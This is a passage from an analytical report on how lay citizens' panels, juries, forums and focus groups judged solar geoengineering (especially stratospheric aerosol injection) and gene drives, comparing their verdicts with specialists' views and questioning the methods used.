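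The citizens scored the options the same day. Each group of criteria had a sheet with one question, such as how likely the option was to reduce global warming, and each person marked a cross on a line for every option. Anyone unsure could mark two crosses, one pessimistic and one optimistic. Twelve citizens scored (the thirteenth was ill), and only six ever used two crosses. All twelve copied their marks onto a shared poster, discussed the ones that stood out, and could move their own. Finally, each person spread 20 sticky dots across the criteria to show how much each mattered. The specialists did much the same in private interviews, giving a low and a high score out of 10, and could also rule an option out on principle.

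The overall score of option *i* is a weighted sum,

$$R_i = \sum_c S_{ic} W_c$$

where $S_{ic}$ is its score on criterion *c* and $W_c$ is the weight of that criterion. The volcanologist's interview, which Bellamy prints, supplies real scores for an example. The weights below are invented, but they follow the volcanologist's remarks that safety and effectiveness mattered most and that cost should not drive the decision. A high score is always good, so a 10 for cost means very cheap.

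| Criterion | Weight | Aerosol injection, low–high | Offshore wind, low–high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 30% | 2–4 | 9–10 |
| Efficacy | 25% | 7–8 | 2–4 |
| Public acceptability | 15% | 1–3 | 6–8 |
| Time to develop | 15% | 4–6 | 7–8 |
| Time to take effect | 10% | 9–10 | 6–9 |
| Cost | 5% | 8–10 | 3–6 |
| **Weighted total** | | **4.40–6.05** | **5.90–7.60** |

The low total for aerosol injection, for instance, is 0.30 × 2 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.10 × 9 + 0.05 × 8 = 4.40. Wind is ahead, but the ranges just overlap, so someone optimistic about aerosols and pessimistic about wind would reverse the order. If an assessment covers only efficacy, time to take effect and cost, weighted equally, aerosol injection is well ahead on the same person's scores, with 8.0 to 9.3 against 3.7 to 6.3 for wind. The Norfolk researchers think roughly this happened in earlier assessments.

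### Where aerosol injection ranked

Both groups of citizens, one of men and one of women, ranked voluntary low-carbon living first among the seven core options, offshore wind second, biochar third, aerosol injection fifth and business as usual last. The men ranked air capture sixth, partly because of its cost. The women ranked the carbon market sixth, apparently after misunderstanding what it involved; some of them talked about wars over carbon credits.

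The specialists as a group ranked the same two options highest and put aerosol injection sixth, just above business as usual. Four of the twelve ruled out aerosol injection on principle, while five ruled out business as usual. The industry specialists differed from the others and put air capture first.

Bellamy and colleagues thought this agreement remarkable for a process meant to bring out differences. It is less complete when one looks at the reasons. The table shows how the two sides scored aerosol injection, with the criteria in the citizens' order of importance. (The women put ethics just ahead of society.)

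| Criteria | Citizens | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | High | Poor |
| Feasibility | Moderate | Poor |
| Environment | Very poor | Very poor |
| Economics | Moderate | Moderate |
| Safety | Poor | Not a separate group |
| Society | Poor | Very poor |
| Ethics | Poor | Very poor |

Citizens and specialists differed on efficacy partly because they defined it differently. The question on the citizens' sheet was about global warming, which reflective particles would probably reduce. Several specialists took efficacy to mean lowering greenhouse gases, which the particles would not do.

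A more important disagreement concerned the winning option, voluntary low-carbon living. The citizens thought it the most effective option. The specialists scored it very poorly for efficacy, mainly because they doubted that enough people would change how they live, but it still came top of their combined ranking because it did well on many other criteria. A weighted sum can let an option that achieves little win because it does no harm, which is a serious weakness of the method for anyone whose main worry is a climate catastrophe. Bellamy concedes that voluntary low-carbon living may be palatable but insufficient.

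A low rank also did not mean that citizens rejected an option. One of the women suggested an extra exercise, in which each person divided ten imaginary eggs among the core options other than business as usual. About 77% of the eggs went to cutting emissions, but nine of the twelve citizens gave at least one egg to some form of geoengineering, and five gave at least one to aerosol injection. Most of those five were hedging across several kinds of geoengineering.

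The researchers defined the wind option as increasing wind's share of energy, but the aerosol option as "focusing research and development" on injection. The citizens' comments on aerosol injection were nearly all about using it, so their scores are poor evidence of whether they wanted research.

### How much the possible catastrophes counted

The citizens touched on all three main dangers. They understood that someone would have to keep the injections going, but they described stopping as going "back to square one", which misses the most alarming part, how fast the temperature would rise. They raised this point under efficacy, as a benefit that might not last, rather than under safety. Conflict between countries came up under ethics, when one man imagined country A making the decision and country B suffering for it. The citizens paid the most attention to ecological side effects, especially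 the possibility of drastically altered weather, and these account for the very poor score on the environment.

The specialists went into more detail, describing the rapid warming that would follow a sudden stop and shifts in rainfall that could threaten sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian monsoon. One feared tipping parts of the Earth system into a different state. Another said the ethics of one country acting alone were "tantamount to war".

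These dangers had only a small effect on the citizens' ranking. Eight of the twelve gave efficacy their highest or joint-highest weight. Environment came third and safety fifth, while ethics, the criterion under which the citizens had discussed conflict, came last or second to last. The score sheets were also badly suited to rare disasters. Citizens used them to rate how likely an option was to have negative impacts on people, not how severe those impacts would be. On a literal reading, a near-certain minor nuisance would count against an option more than a small chance of famine. Citizens may well have allowed for severity when they marked the line, but there is no way to tell from the scores.

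The citizens were clearer about the other possible catastrophe, climate change itself. They scored business as usual as the worst of all the options, including aerosol injection, on efficacy, environment and safety. The specialists disagreed about whether it was worse than aerosol injection. The volcanologist thought business as usual could never be the better choice, an engineer thought the risks were about equal, and a climate scientist thought aerosols would make matters worse.

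### Two surveys and a jury in Germany

Merk and colleagues compared three groups of people to find out whether views of aerosol injection and bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) depend on how much people have learned and discussed. BECCS involves growing crops, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide.

The first set of participants, who matched Germany's internet users by age, sex and region, answered an online survey. They read a short text on climate change, then 265 of them read about aerosol injection and 258 about BECCS, including the risks and benefits of each. The second set, 399 people who had clicked on Facebook advertisements, read about aerosol injection and then saw an invented statement for or against it, attributed to a politician, a scientist or a citizens' jury. They were young (30 on average) and unusually well educated.

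The third set was a real citizens' jury. The organisers recruited people by dialling random telephone numbers. Twenty-five came to the first of three weekends in early 2018, and 17 stayed to the end. The jurors heard scientists discuss the climate, the technologies, the economics and the ethical arguments on both sides. They also questioned the scientists, talked in small groups and wrote a report.

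Many of the survey respondents had no settled view. In the first survey, 31% answered "don't know" when asked whether to use aerosol injection, but only 4.5% did so when asked whether to research it. The second survey didn't offer "don't know" as an answer, and far more people chose the middle of the scale. Those people were also the least sure of their answers, so a middle score may often mean that the respondent had no opinion. After reading the invented statement, respondents were less uncertain on average, falling from 41 to 34 on a scale from 1 to 101. Neither the supposed speaker's identity nor the side the speaker took affected their uncertainty.

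Jury members were more opposed than the first survey's respondents to using aerosol injection and to researching it, and more likely to say that nobody should ever use it, however bad climate change became. The two groups did not differ on any of these three questions about BECCS. In their report, the jury members rejected aerosol injection except on a limited scale, as a last resort in a "climate emergency", and alongside rigorous emission cuts.

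So the jury reintroduced the idea of an emergency as a condition. The members may not have thought of it unaided, since the questionnaire they filled in after the first weekend already included a question about using the technology "no matter how bad" the impacts were. Overall, the German study did less than the Norfolk one to avoid a narrow framing. It did not start from an emergency, and the briefings began with climate change in general, but the agenda consisted of two geoengineering technologies. The jurors widened it by proposing alternatives such as biochar. They accepted biochar rather uncritically and overestimated how much carbon it could remove.

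Merk and colleagues conclude that taking part in the jury made people more sceptical of aerosol injection. That may be true, but comparing the jurors with survey respondents does not establish it, because they were different people. The jurors were 59 years old on average, against 45 for the respondents, and 43% of them had already heard of aerosol injection, against 17%. Eight of the original 25 jurors had dropped out. There was no control group, and the jurors first gave their views after a weekend of briefings, so there is no record of what they thought beforehand. The difference is statistically significant, but significance tests of this kind usually assume that people answer independently, and the 17 remaining jurors had listened to the same speakers and to each other.

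One jury can show that lay people with plenty of time and a range of experts may come to reject aerosol injection, and on what terms they would make an exception, but it cannot show what proportion of Germans would agree. Merk and her co-authors do not record how much the jury worried about sudden termination or war. They give more detail on BECCS, which the jurors feared would harm biodiversity and the food supply.

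The jury's own split is a further reason for caution. To write the report, eight members chose to work on BECCS and nine on aerosol injection. The two groups' earlier ratings had been almost identical. By the end, both strongly opposed using aerosol injection, but all nine in the aerosol group favoured research into it, while most of the BECCS group opposed it. Because members chose their own groups, they may have differed from the start in ways the questionnaire missed. But if members of one jury could disagree this much, a second jury might well have reached a different verdict on research. Forums in the United States and a public dialogue in Britain took up that question directly.

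## Whether research on solar geoengineering should go ahead

Specialists disagree about whether to research solar geoengineering, as well as whether to use it. Supporters of research want to know what the technology would do before anyone has to decide whether to use it. Opponents fear a "slippery slope", in which research builds momentum towards use, and a "moral hazard", in which the prospect of a technical fix weakens the will to cut emissions. One open letter supporting research has 110 signatures, and another calling for an international agreement not to use the technology has 500, according to Hopkins Van Mil's *Solar radiation modification* (2026), the report on a British public dialogue.

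Lay people considered the question in that 2025 dialogue and in two American forums in 2018. In both countries, most participants wanted some research to continue, with conditions, and were much warier of anything larger. It is less clear how much their answers depended on how the organisers asked the question.

### Who set the agenda in Boston and Phoenix

In September 2018 CSPO, the Arizona State University centre that had worked on the NASA asteroid forum, held one-day forums on solar geoengineering research in Phoenix, with 88 people, and Boston, with 83. A team at Harvard was then planning a small experiment with aerosols in the stratosphere.

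CSPO began with focus groups of lay people, 14 in Phoenix and 17 in Washington, who discussed the subject with very little background before learning more. Safety ranked first in both cities. CSPO then sorted the groups' concerns into categories from the expert literature. Governance, which included who pays and who has influence, made up 44% of the concerns and uncertainty 31%. Moral hazard made up 6% and the slippery slope 3%, although both are prominent in the expert debate.

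About 20 outside experts met in Washington that May to discuss these results and help decide what the forums should cover. They included people from the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Environmental Defense Fund. CSPO also approached Friends of the Earth and ETC Group, which campaign against geoengineering, but neither sent anyone or commented on the design. John Dykema of Harvard, lead author of a 2014 proposal for the stratospheric experiment, helped review the briefing material and answer participants' questions. CSPO's published comparison of expert and lay views uses the literature rather than a tally of what the Washington experts said, so it shows only roughly how far they and the lay groups differed.

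Participants mostly agreed that the briefing was unbiased, rating that statement 1.9 on a scale from 1 (absolutely agree) to 7 (absolutely disagree). They were close to neutral, at 3.7, on whether it left out relevant information. The organisers had chosen them for diversity from volunteers who answered advertisements, and had limited the number of climate researchers and activists. Everyone at both forums had a high-school diploma, and 40% of those in Boston had a graduate degree, compared with 17% of the state's adults.

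### What the tables chose

Participants sat at 26 tables, and each table built a research plan out of cards. The cards offered five directions, which tables could combine: no research, computer modelling and laboratory work, small field trials, a large decentralised programme, and a coordinated national programme. *Cooling a Warming Planet?* (Kaplan, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) reports that 15 tables kept to small-scale research and 10 included a large programme. The remaining table chose "no research" but also chose modelling and small field trials.

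People rating the options alone were less cautious than their tables had been. Some 71% supported a coordinated national programme "somewhat" or "very much", though only seven tables had included one in their plans. Another option, having no research, was supported by 12%.

Each table also chose between one and four methods to study.

| Method | How it would work | Tables choosing it |
|---|---|---|
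| Cool infrastructure | Makes roofs, roads and other surfaces more reflective | 100% |
| Sea ice thickening | Builds up ice, which reflects sunlight | 89% |
| Marine cloud brightening | Sprays sea salt into low clouds | 65% |
| Ocean micro-bubbling | Makes the sea surface paler with tiny bubbles | 46% |
| Stratospheric aerosol injection | Spreads reflective particles high in the atmosphere | 15% |
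| Cirrus cloud thinning | Thins high clouds that trap heat | 8% |

Support for research was largely support for studying pale roofs and thicker ice. Only four tables wanted to study aerosol injection, the method that scientists discuss most and the one behind the worst scenarios. Tables were limited to four choices, so leaving a method out did not necessarily mean rejecting it. But they left about a fifth of their choices unused, so some could have added aerosols and didn't. Many said they wanted to avoid putting chemicals into the atmosphere.

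#### Funders and rules

Universities and philanthropies were the most popular funders, both with the tables and with individuals.

| Funder | Tables choosing it | Individuals supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 77% | 89% |
| Philanthropies | 69% | 86% |
| Civilian federal government | 54% | 71% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 35% | 72% |
| Corporations | 19% | 51% |
| Military | 15% | 40% |

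Some of this rests on misunderstandings. The briefing gave Arizona State's total research spending, most of which the university could not freely redirect. Kaplan and colleagues admit that this probably made universities look richer than they are. More participants credited philanthropies with good motives than credited any other funder. At the one table the organisers describe in detail, people also misunderstood how far philanthropies are formally accountable to the public.

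Each table of participants picked five policies for governing the research from a list of 15. Sixteen tables picked giving researchers a presence in policymaking, the most popular policy, and two picked protecting intellectual property, the least popular. Participants cared more about openness and flexibility than about public involvement or enforcement. They disagreed about who should be in charge. Most Boston tables wanted an independent advisory committee, often alongside other bodies, while the Phoenix tables reached little agreement.

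#### How conditional was the support?

Kaplan and colleagues found that 130 of the 171 participants attached conditions to research in their written comments. The most common concern was whether the data would be accurate and reliable (53 statements). Others called for appropriate governance (35) or for computer and laboratory work to come first (33). The total is probably too high, because it includes remarks that don't set a condition, such as the comment that small-scale research is cost-effective.

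In the last session, tables considered imaginary developments, among them severe sea-level rise, a Chinese research programme and an international resolution calling for a moratorium on research. Thirteen of the 23 tables that responded suggested some change to their plans, but none included it in the final version of its plan. Their support may have been less conditional than it sounded, but it was also late in the day, people were tired, and observers thought they were reluctant to reopen agreements that had taken hours to reach.

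Participants were also less sure about how the results would be used than about almost anything else in the evaluation. In 2023 the White House published a federal research plan with an initial framework for transparency, public engagement and risk management, according to CSPO's *Engineering our Planet* (2026). Transparency was the forums' clearest demand, but it is such a common demand that its inclusion in the plan is weak evidence that the forums influenced it.

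### The British dialogue

British funders had already decided to pay for research. The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), was putting £10.5 million into four computer-modelling projects on solar radiation modification (SRM), another name for solar geoengineering. ARIA, a separate government agency, had a £56.8 million programme that included small outdoor experiments. NERC and Sciencewise, a public engagement programme, commissioned the dialogue in April 2025, and the research company Hopkins Van Mil ran it.

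The Sortition Foundation selected 56 people from those who had volunteered for its earlier exercises but had not got a place, and 52 stayed to the end. The quotas covered attitudes to climate change as well as the usual traits, and two participants called themselves climate sceptics. Between 9 September and 16 October 2025, the participants met online for three evenings and in person for one day in Glasgow, Chester, Exeter or Peterborough. They spent more than 17 hours on the subject, including online tasks, and heard from 19 specialists.

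The organisers wanted to know what participants thought of research, how funders and governments should manage it, and what would have to be settled before anyone used the technology. Participants did not vote. Hopkins Van Mil writes "many" or "most" where all or almost all participants seemed to agree, so its summary does not show small differences in support.

Nearly all participants supported research, particularly computer modelling, if it had safeguards. They were divided about outdoor experiments. Some thought models were too simple, or worried that there would not be time to develop better ones, while others feared that an experiment could make matters worse. Nearly all were much less supportive of large experiments and actual use, but only a few ruled out use altogether, and many would keep it as a last resort.

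They agreed on six principles for research:

- do no harm to people or the environment;
- do not distract from cutting emissions;
- work internationally, with fair treatment of poorer countries and global oversight;
- inform the public and involve it in decisions;
- put the public good and future generations first;
- be honest, open and accountable.

Participants disagreed about a seventh proposal, to exclude research done for profit. Some expected companies to cut corners, while others thought a ban was unrealistic and preferred strict regulation. The question already has practical relevance in the United States, where several companies are beginning to develop and use solar geoengineering methods, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) from the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

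The participants understood the possible catastrophe of "termination shock" better than the Norfolk citizens had. The glossary covered this rapid warming after a sudden stop, and some participants wanted research into an exit strategy. In all four locations, people also took seriously the possibility that a state might use the technology as a weapon, for instance to cause drought, although a speaker had told them this was unlikely.

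#### Speakers and influence

The specialists included the leaders of all four NERC projects and a representative of ARIA. One participant said that hearing from "someone doing the science" had "turned my whole mind in favour". This is a reason to be cautious about the level of support, but the programme was not one-sided. An ethicist joined a climate scientist at each of the four in-person sessions, and some of the 19 specialists publicly oppose the research, as Noble (2026) notes in *Broad support for SRM research within bounds, report finds*. Jack Stilgoe, who chaired the oversight group, had co-written the 2013 paper *Why solar radiation management geoengineering and democracy won't mix*.

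So far, the dialogue's effect on the programme has been mainly promises. NERC agreed to work with the government, ARIA and the funded researchers on a framework for research. UKRI's *Public dialogue explores solar radiation modification research* adds that the findings will inform the four projects and future work. Participants could not stop the modelling, which was already funded. They did not examine outdoor experiments in depth, and Hopkins Van Mil recommends a separate dialogue on those. An independent evaluation, due in mid-2026, was to assess the early effects on research and policy.

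### Hopes and fears in 22 countries

Both exercises took place in rich countries, but solar geoengineering could affect everyone. For a study published in 2024, researchers held 44 focus groups in 22 countries, one urban and one rural in each, with 323 people in all. These were much less intensive than the American and British exercises. Participants received a short handout a week beforehand, spent little more than an hour on solar geoengineering, and did not question any experts. The researchers also excluded anyone who denied that the climate was changing.

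Groups in the global South were more hopeful about the technology than those in the North and more favourable to small field tests. Southern groups described the damage from warming as immediate, while some groups in northern Europe saw it as a problem mainly for other places. Southern groups also had a wider range of worries, especially about food supplies and rich countries' record on cutting emissions and sharing technology. Most Northern groups but only three Southern ones compared the proposals to science fiction.

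There were some large differences within the South. Groups in China, India and Saudi Arabia did not discuss geopolitical agendas and were fairly confident in their countries' technical abilities. Participants in Kenya, Nigeria and the Dominican Republic doubted that their countries would have much influence over a decision made by stronger powers. Nearly everywhere, participants thought an international body should ideally take charge, but many doubted that one could work.

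### A considered judgment or the middle of the menu?

Kaplan and colleagues accept the support for research as genuine. They argue that most participants wanted more knowledge but recognised that reliable knowledge would be hard to get. They also think participants could tell research from use, since only 3% of the written statements treated use as already happening or as the assumed goal. Hopkins Van Mil points to similar views in an earlier British dialogue, held in 2012, where participants gave conditional support to basic research and a proposed field trial but would not endorse use without strong international control.

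The consistency could also come from the way organisers ask. In Boston and Phoenix, the cards ran from no research to a national programme, which made modelling and small trials the obvious compromise. The British participants had no such set of options, but their main task was to write principles, "red lines" and conditions for research, which is hard to do while opposing research altogether. None of the 44 focus groups discussed a ban. The researchers partly blame their own question, which asked what should happen before anyone considered using the technology.

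Still, the options offered to participants cannot fully explain these results. Participants in Boston and Phoenix could choose "no research", and few wanted it. The researchers who ran the focus groups also surveyed people in 30 countries. The public did not prefer a ban to further assessment in any of them, although sizeable minorities supported a ban. However, lay people do not always approve of research after a thorough briefing. Most of the German jurors who had worked on bioenergy opposed research into aerosol injection. Few people who learn about solar geoengineering seem to want to stop scientists from modelling it.

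The evidence on field trials is much weaker, because many people misunderstood what a small trial can show. Focus groups that favoured small tests usually wanted them to reveal widespread effects. A small release of aerosols can teach scientists about particles and air chemistry, but they would need something close to full use to learn how aerosols would change rainfall across continents. A minority in the American forums made a similar point, while many more expected small trials to expose the risks before anyone went further. Some of the support for trials might disappear if organisers explained this limit.

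The answers on aerosol injection also depended on the question. American groups that distrusted it left it off their list of methods to study, whereas British participants with similar worries concluded that it needed more study. Unlike the British, the Americans had to choose among methods, and many seem to have chosen the ones they would be happiest to see used. Someone could therefore cite the American result as opposition to aerosol research and the British one as support for it, though participants' attitudes may be much the same in both countries.

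The American and British exercises also differed on moral hazard, the concern that research could weaken efforts to cut emissions. American discussion tables ranked it low among six considerations, well below direct risks and a better understanding of the climate, and the organisers concluded that participants did not find it a compelling reason to bar research. In Britain it became one of the six principles. The two results are compatible, since people can accept research and still insist that it must not replace emission cuts. But neither exercise made participants choose between the two. The American briefing described the research as cheap, and the British participants stipulated that it should not divert money or attention from cutting emissions.

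Critics can read the conditions as close to a refusal. Macnaghten and Szerszynski concluded in *Living the global social experiment* (2013) that the public would accept solar geoengineering only under very specific and highly contingent conditions. The British participants wanted a global system of governance before anyone used it, and many of them thought global agreement almost impossible. Participants who held both views in effect opposed use in any foreseeable circumstances, except perhaps in an emergency. Opponents of research see this as a reason not to begin it, since it could lead to use. Participants were able to separate research from use in a discussion, but this does not show that governments would do so.

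New exercises could test some of this directly. *Building Capacity for Public Engagement on Solar Geoengineering* (Jinnah, Dove and colleagues, 2025) provides a briefing book and describes three methods: workshops to build people's knowledge, the card-and-table format of the 2018 forums, and deliberative polling. One co-author, Mahmud Farooque, co-led the American forums. Another, Shuchi Talati, who founded a non-profit that promotes public deliberation on solar geoengineering, spoke at the British dialogue. A deliberative poll with a control group would be the most useful of the three methods here, because it would show how far the event itself changed people's minds. Organisers could also include a moratorium as an option on the questionnaire for a randomly chosen half of the participants. If support for small trials were much lower in that half, the middle-option explanation would look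 much stronger.

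## Gene drives and earlier panels on genetic engineering

A gene drive is a genetic element that more than half of an organism's offspring inherit, so a few released animals could change a whole wild population, including animals in other countries. Even a gene drive from a small trial could keep spreading, whereas particles from a small solar geoengineering trial would fall out of the air within a few years. Scientists hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria and the rats that eat the eggs of island birds.

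Lay panels have discussed genetic engineering since the 1980s, but mostly in crops and food. Panels on gene drives are much harder to find.

### How a gene drive spreads

Most animals have two copies of each gene and pass on one at random. An engineered gene on one chromosome therefore reaches about half of the offspring, and it stays rare unless it helps its carriers survive or breed. The gene drives now under discussion avoid this limit with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. In *Deficits of Public Deliberation in U.S. Oversight for Gene-Edited Organisms*, Kuzma explains that the engineered chromosome carries the CRISPR system along with any other new genes. CRISPR cuts the partner chromosome at the matching point, and the cell repairs the cut by copying in the engineered stretch. An animal that inherited one copy of the drive then has two in the cells that make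 its eggs or sperm, so nearly all its offspring inherit the drive, and the copying happens again in them.

To see how fast this goes, take a large population that mates at random. Let *q* be the drive's share of all copies of the gene, and suppose that the copying succeeds in a fraction *c* of cases. A share *q*² of the animals have two drive copies and always pass one on. A share 2*q*(1 − *q*) have one drive copy, and pass it on with probability (1 + *c*)/2 instead of 1/2. In the next generation the drive's share is therefore

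$$q' = q^2 + 2q(1-q)\cdot\frac{1+c}{2} = q + c\,q(1-q)$$

If *c* is zero, the drive is an ordinary gene and its share stays the same. If the drive starts at 1% and copying works 90% of the time, its share in the next generation is 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 1.89%. While the drive is rare, its share nearly doubles each generation.

| Generation | Ordinary gene | Drive, 90% copying | Drive, perfect copying |
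|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1% | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| 6 | 1% | 37.3% | 47.4% |
| 8 | 1% | 80.2% | 92.4% |
| 10 | 1% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |

Mosquitoes can have ten generations in about a year. Real drives would probably spread less effectively than the table shows, because wild animals don't form one well-mixed population and because some cuts heal without copying the drive, leaving a mutation that CRISPR can no longer cut. Natural selection will favour such mutations if the drive harms its carriers, as any drive meant to wipe out a population must, for instance by letting only males survive.

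There is a natural precedent, though. The common laboratory fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, picked up a gene drive called the P element, which reached every wild population of the species on six continents in the mid-twentieth century. *Mice Against Ticks*, a paper on a community-guided project to edit wild mice, cites this alongside models in which self-propagating CRISPR drives reach most populations that interbreed, and adds that very few proposed uses are meant to affect an entire species.

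Losing a species of mosquito would be a catastrophe in this report's sense only if many people died as a result. Gene drives are still relevant because one country could make an irreversible decision for its neighbours, and because Kuzma thinks it will be nearly impossible to quantify the risks before any release. A panel on gene drives has no figure like the 10% chance of impact that the NASA participants could argue about.

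### Consensus conferences on genetic engineering

Denmark's first consensus conference, in 1987, was about genetic engineering in industry and agriculture. The lay panel, small like most Danish panels (usually 10 to 16 people), opposed public funding for the genetic engineering of animals, and parliament left such work out of the first national biotechnology research programme. Few lay panels on any technology have had such a clear result, although some politicians may already have favoured leaving it out.

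Britain borrowed the format in November 1994, when the Science Museum in London held a conference on plant biotechnology, funded by the research council for that field. Sixteen volunteers questioned experts on subjects including environmental risk, patents and the effects on poorer countries. They gave plant biotechnology qualified support and wanted clear labels on genetically modified food. The government had not commissioned the conference, which had little visible effect on policy.

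In 1999 Denmark, Canada and Australia each held a consensus conference on genetically modified food with about 15 lay members. Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck (2001) compared the three in *Publics at the Technology Table* and found broadly similar concerns. Dryzek, Goodin and colleagues (2009) looked at a wider set of panels on modified food in *Promethean Elites Encounter Precautionary Publics* and argued that lay panels are almost always more cautious than the people who govern.

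The effect on policy varied much more between countries. In *Deliberative Innovation to Different Effect*, Dryzek and Tucker (2008) compared conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States. Danish institutions made the panel part of normal policymaking, French officials used theirs to manage a controversy, and the American panel served mainly as advocacy.

The panels' cautious verdicts may partly reflect the kind of people who volunteer for several days of discussion about genetically modified food. The panels were also judging products that a government can, at least in principle, recall or confine to a field. Their verdicts suggest that a panel on gene drives would lean towards caution, but they don't show how strongly.

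### Twelve groups and a gene drive for rats

New Zealand aims to be free of rats, stoats and possums by 2050, and many people there doubt that traps and poison will be enough. *National Conversations on Genetic Technologies for Environmental Purposes* (McEntee, Medvecky and colleagues, 2024) describes how 12 small groups considered a gene drive for rats, among other uses of genetic technology.

Each group had up to four members. They read aloud from cards that gave 12 perspectives on genetic technology, then from eight cards about the pest, the existing methods of controlling it and the new method. Each group tried to agree on which tools the country should have in its "toolbox" and wrote down any cautions. The groups had 90 minutes for two of these scenarios. They could ask the researchers questions or look things up on their phones, but they did not hear from a panel of experts.

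Three of the 12 groups decisively supported the gene drive. None decisively opposed it, two were unsure, and the other seven were somewhere in between. The gene drive had the least support of the four scenarios. Almost half of the groups that considered a gene-silencing treatment for myrtle rust, a fungal disease of trees, decisively supported it.

Nearly everyone agreed that the rats had to be removed, and some groups liked the idea of sparing them a slow death by poison. The groups were cautious mainly because so little was known about the technology. Several wanted trials in containment or on a remote island, although some doubted that containment would work. One group asked whether its members were the right people to make the decision.

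Participants repeatedly raised the risk of the drive spreading across borders. "Rats can jump onto ships and go anywhere," one group wrote. Others asked who would pay if something went wrong, or pointed out that other governments would have to agree. A few cautions were about the drive jumping to other mammals, including humans, or someone turning the technology into a weapon. People thought of these dangers after less than an hour, although the organisers had asked for cautions in general, not for disasters. The cards may have prompted some of these ideas.

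The groups do not give a reliable estimate of what proportion of New Zealanders would agree. Instead of using sortition, the researchers invited people from earlier workshops, who could bring friends, and advertised in newspapers and on community Facebook pages. Some sessions were for university staff and students, or for conservation groups. Across the public workshops, more than half the participants were 55 or older, and men outnumbered women by about two to one.

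Two special sessions, which McEntee and colleagues kept separate from the other results, show how much the outcome can depend on who is recruited. Three groups of social science students all decisively supported the gene drive, with strong cautions. A group from organic farming and anti-GM networks firmly rejected it, and some of its members questioned whether the country needed to get rid of rats at all.

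Te Tira Whakamātaki, a Māori biodiversity network, held separate discussions with Māori researchers, community members and elders active in biosecurity. One scenario was a gene drive to make possums infertile. Across the scenarios, participants stressed *whakapapa*, the lines of descent that connect people and other living things, and wanted any proposal to follow the community's customary procedures. Some were cautiously open to genetic tools under strict conditions. Since many participants already worked in the field, the discussions were closer to a consultation with a particular community than to a lay panel.

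### A "citizens' assembly" of conservation organisations

In 2023 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups, set up what it called a citizens' assembly on synthetic biology, a label that covers gene drives and many other kinds of genetic engineering. Its lottery drew member organisations rather than citizens. According to IUCN (2024), it selected 16, balanced by region and type, and replaced those that declined. Each one sent a delegate, who did not need to know anything about synthetic biology. The 15 who took part in the final meeting included officials from environment ministries and the US State Department, so they weren't a lay panel in the sense used here, even if many of them were new to the subject.

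The delegates had more time than most lay panels, with a five-day training workshop in Nairobi and a six-day meeting in Bangkok. The trainers included the International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology, an intergovernmental body that does research in the field. The delegates voted anonymously and unanimously supported all but two of their principles and recommendations.

The delegates called for precaution, case-by-case decisions, early-warning systems after a release, and ways to reverse or contain it. They also wanted rules on who is liable for damage, and said that no application should go ahead without the support of Indigenous peoples and local communities. But they added that uncertainty "should not unduly delay" a release when the need is urgent. The recommendations do not single out gene drives, so it is unclear how they would have applied "reversibility" to a technology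 whose changes may be permanent.

At its congress in October 2025, IUCN adopted a policy that also takes a case-by-case approach. IUCN stresses that the policy neither supports nor opposes synthetic biology. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology* reports that the congress rejected a moratorium on genetic engineering. According to a 2025 IUCN resolution, the assembly made 80 recommendations. The policy broadly matches them, but a case-by-case approach is also the obvious compromise for a divided membership.

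### Surveys, focus groups and local consent

Other studies of public opinion on genetically modified wildlife are easy to mistake for lay panels. *Gene drives in our future* describes a useful distinction between three groups, made by a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. "Communities" live in or near a possible release site, "stakeholders" have a direct personal or professional interest, and "publics" take part in democratic decisions but may have no direct connection to the release.

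People who plan field trials mostly need to know whether communities agree to them. At an African workshop that the malaria research group Target Malaria helped to organise, participants discussed how a community can agree to a release of mosquitoes. *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* notes that researchers often have no specific guidance on who should make that decision, or how. A village's consent to a trial would be important, but it would not show what the rest of the country or its neighbours thought of the technology.

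Surveys reach a broad public but involve no deliberation. In a British survey, 71% of respondents approved of using genetically modified mosquitoes against disease, according to the Royal Society's *UK public cautiously optimistic about genetic technologies* (2018). The figure is not specific to gene drives, and many kinds of modified mosquito cannot spread indefinitely. Focus groups in California discussed gene drives for mosquitoes. *California Residents' Perceptions of Gene Drive Systems to Control Mosquito-Borne Disease* presents these groups as a way of gathering residents' reactions for scientists, whereas the New Zealand groups had to reach a decision.

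### The argument for asking a broader public

In 2021 the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, published "Gene Editing in the Wild", a collection of essays on whether decisions about altering wild species need public deliberation. Gusmano, Kaebnick and colleagues, in *Introduction to "Public Deliberation about Gene Editing in the Wild"*, give three reasons why they might:

- The moral stakes are high, but most voters pay little attention to the subject, so politicians are unlikely to give it much time.
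- The outcomes are very uncertain, and people also disagree about what it means to protect nature by altering it.
- Both supporters and opponents of the technology have distorted the debate.

The third reason also counts against relying on surveys and referendums. The first reason is less distinctive, because many important subjects bore most voters and few of those subjects get a citizens' assembly.

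Kuzma adds that the American regulatory system gives the public very little say. Agencies invite written comments on major rules but need only consider those about matters within their legal powers. For example, if the Food and Drug Administration reviewed a gene-drive animal as a "new animal drug", it would mainly have to decide whether the drug worked and was safe for the animal, and it could ignore comments about the effects on an ecosystem.

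In 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency allowed the company Oxitec to release modified mosquitoes in Florida and Texas. Kuzma objects that the agency did so without consulting a scientific advisory committee, and without publishing its risk assessment before the public had to comment. In the Florida Keys, only Oxitec gave formal presentations to the local mosquito board, while residents got a few minutes each. Kuzma calls the mosquito a precursor to gene drives. The comparison is loose, because the mosquito's female-killing gene does not copy itself and the company has to keep releasing more insects. But if regulators were this closed about the Oxitec mosquito, there is reason to worry about how they would handle a gene drive that persists without new releases.

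Kuzma proposes combining public deliberation with outside expert review for the first product of each new kind, and certainly for the first gene drive. Kuzma does not want a panel for every product because that would be slow and expensive.

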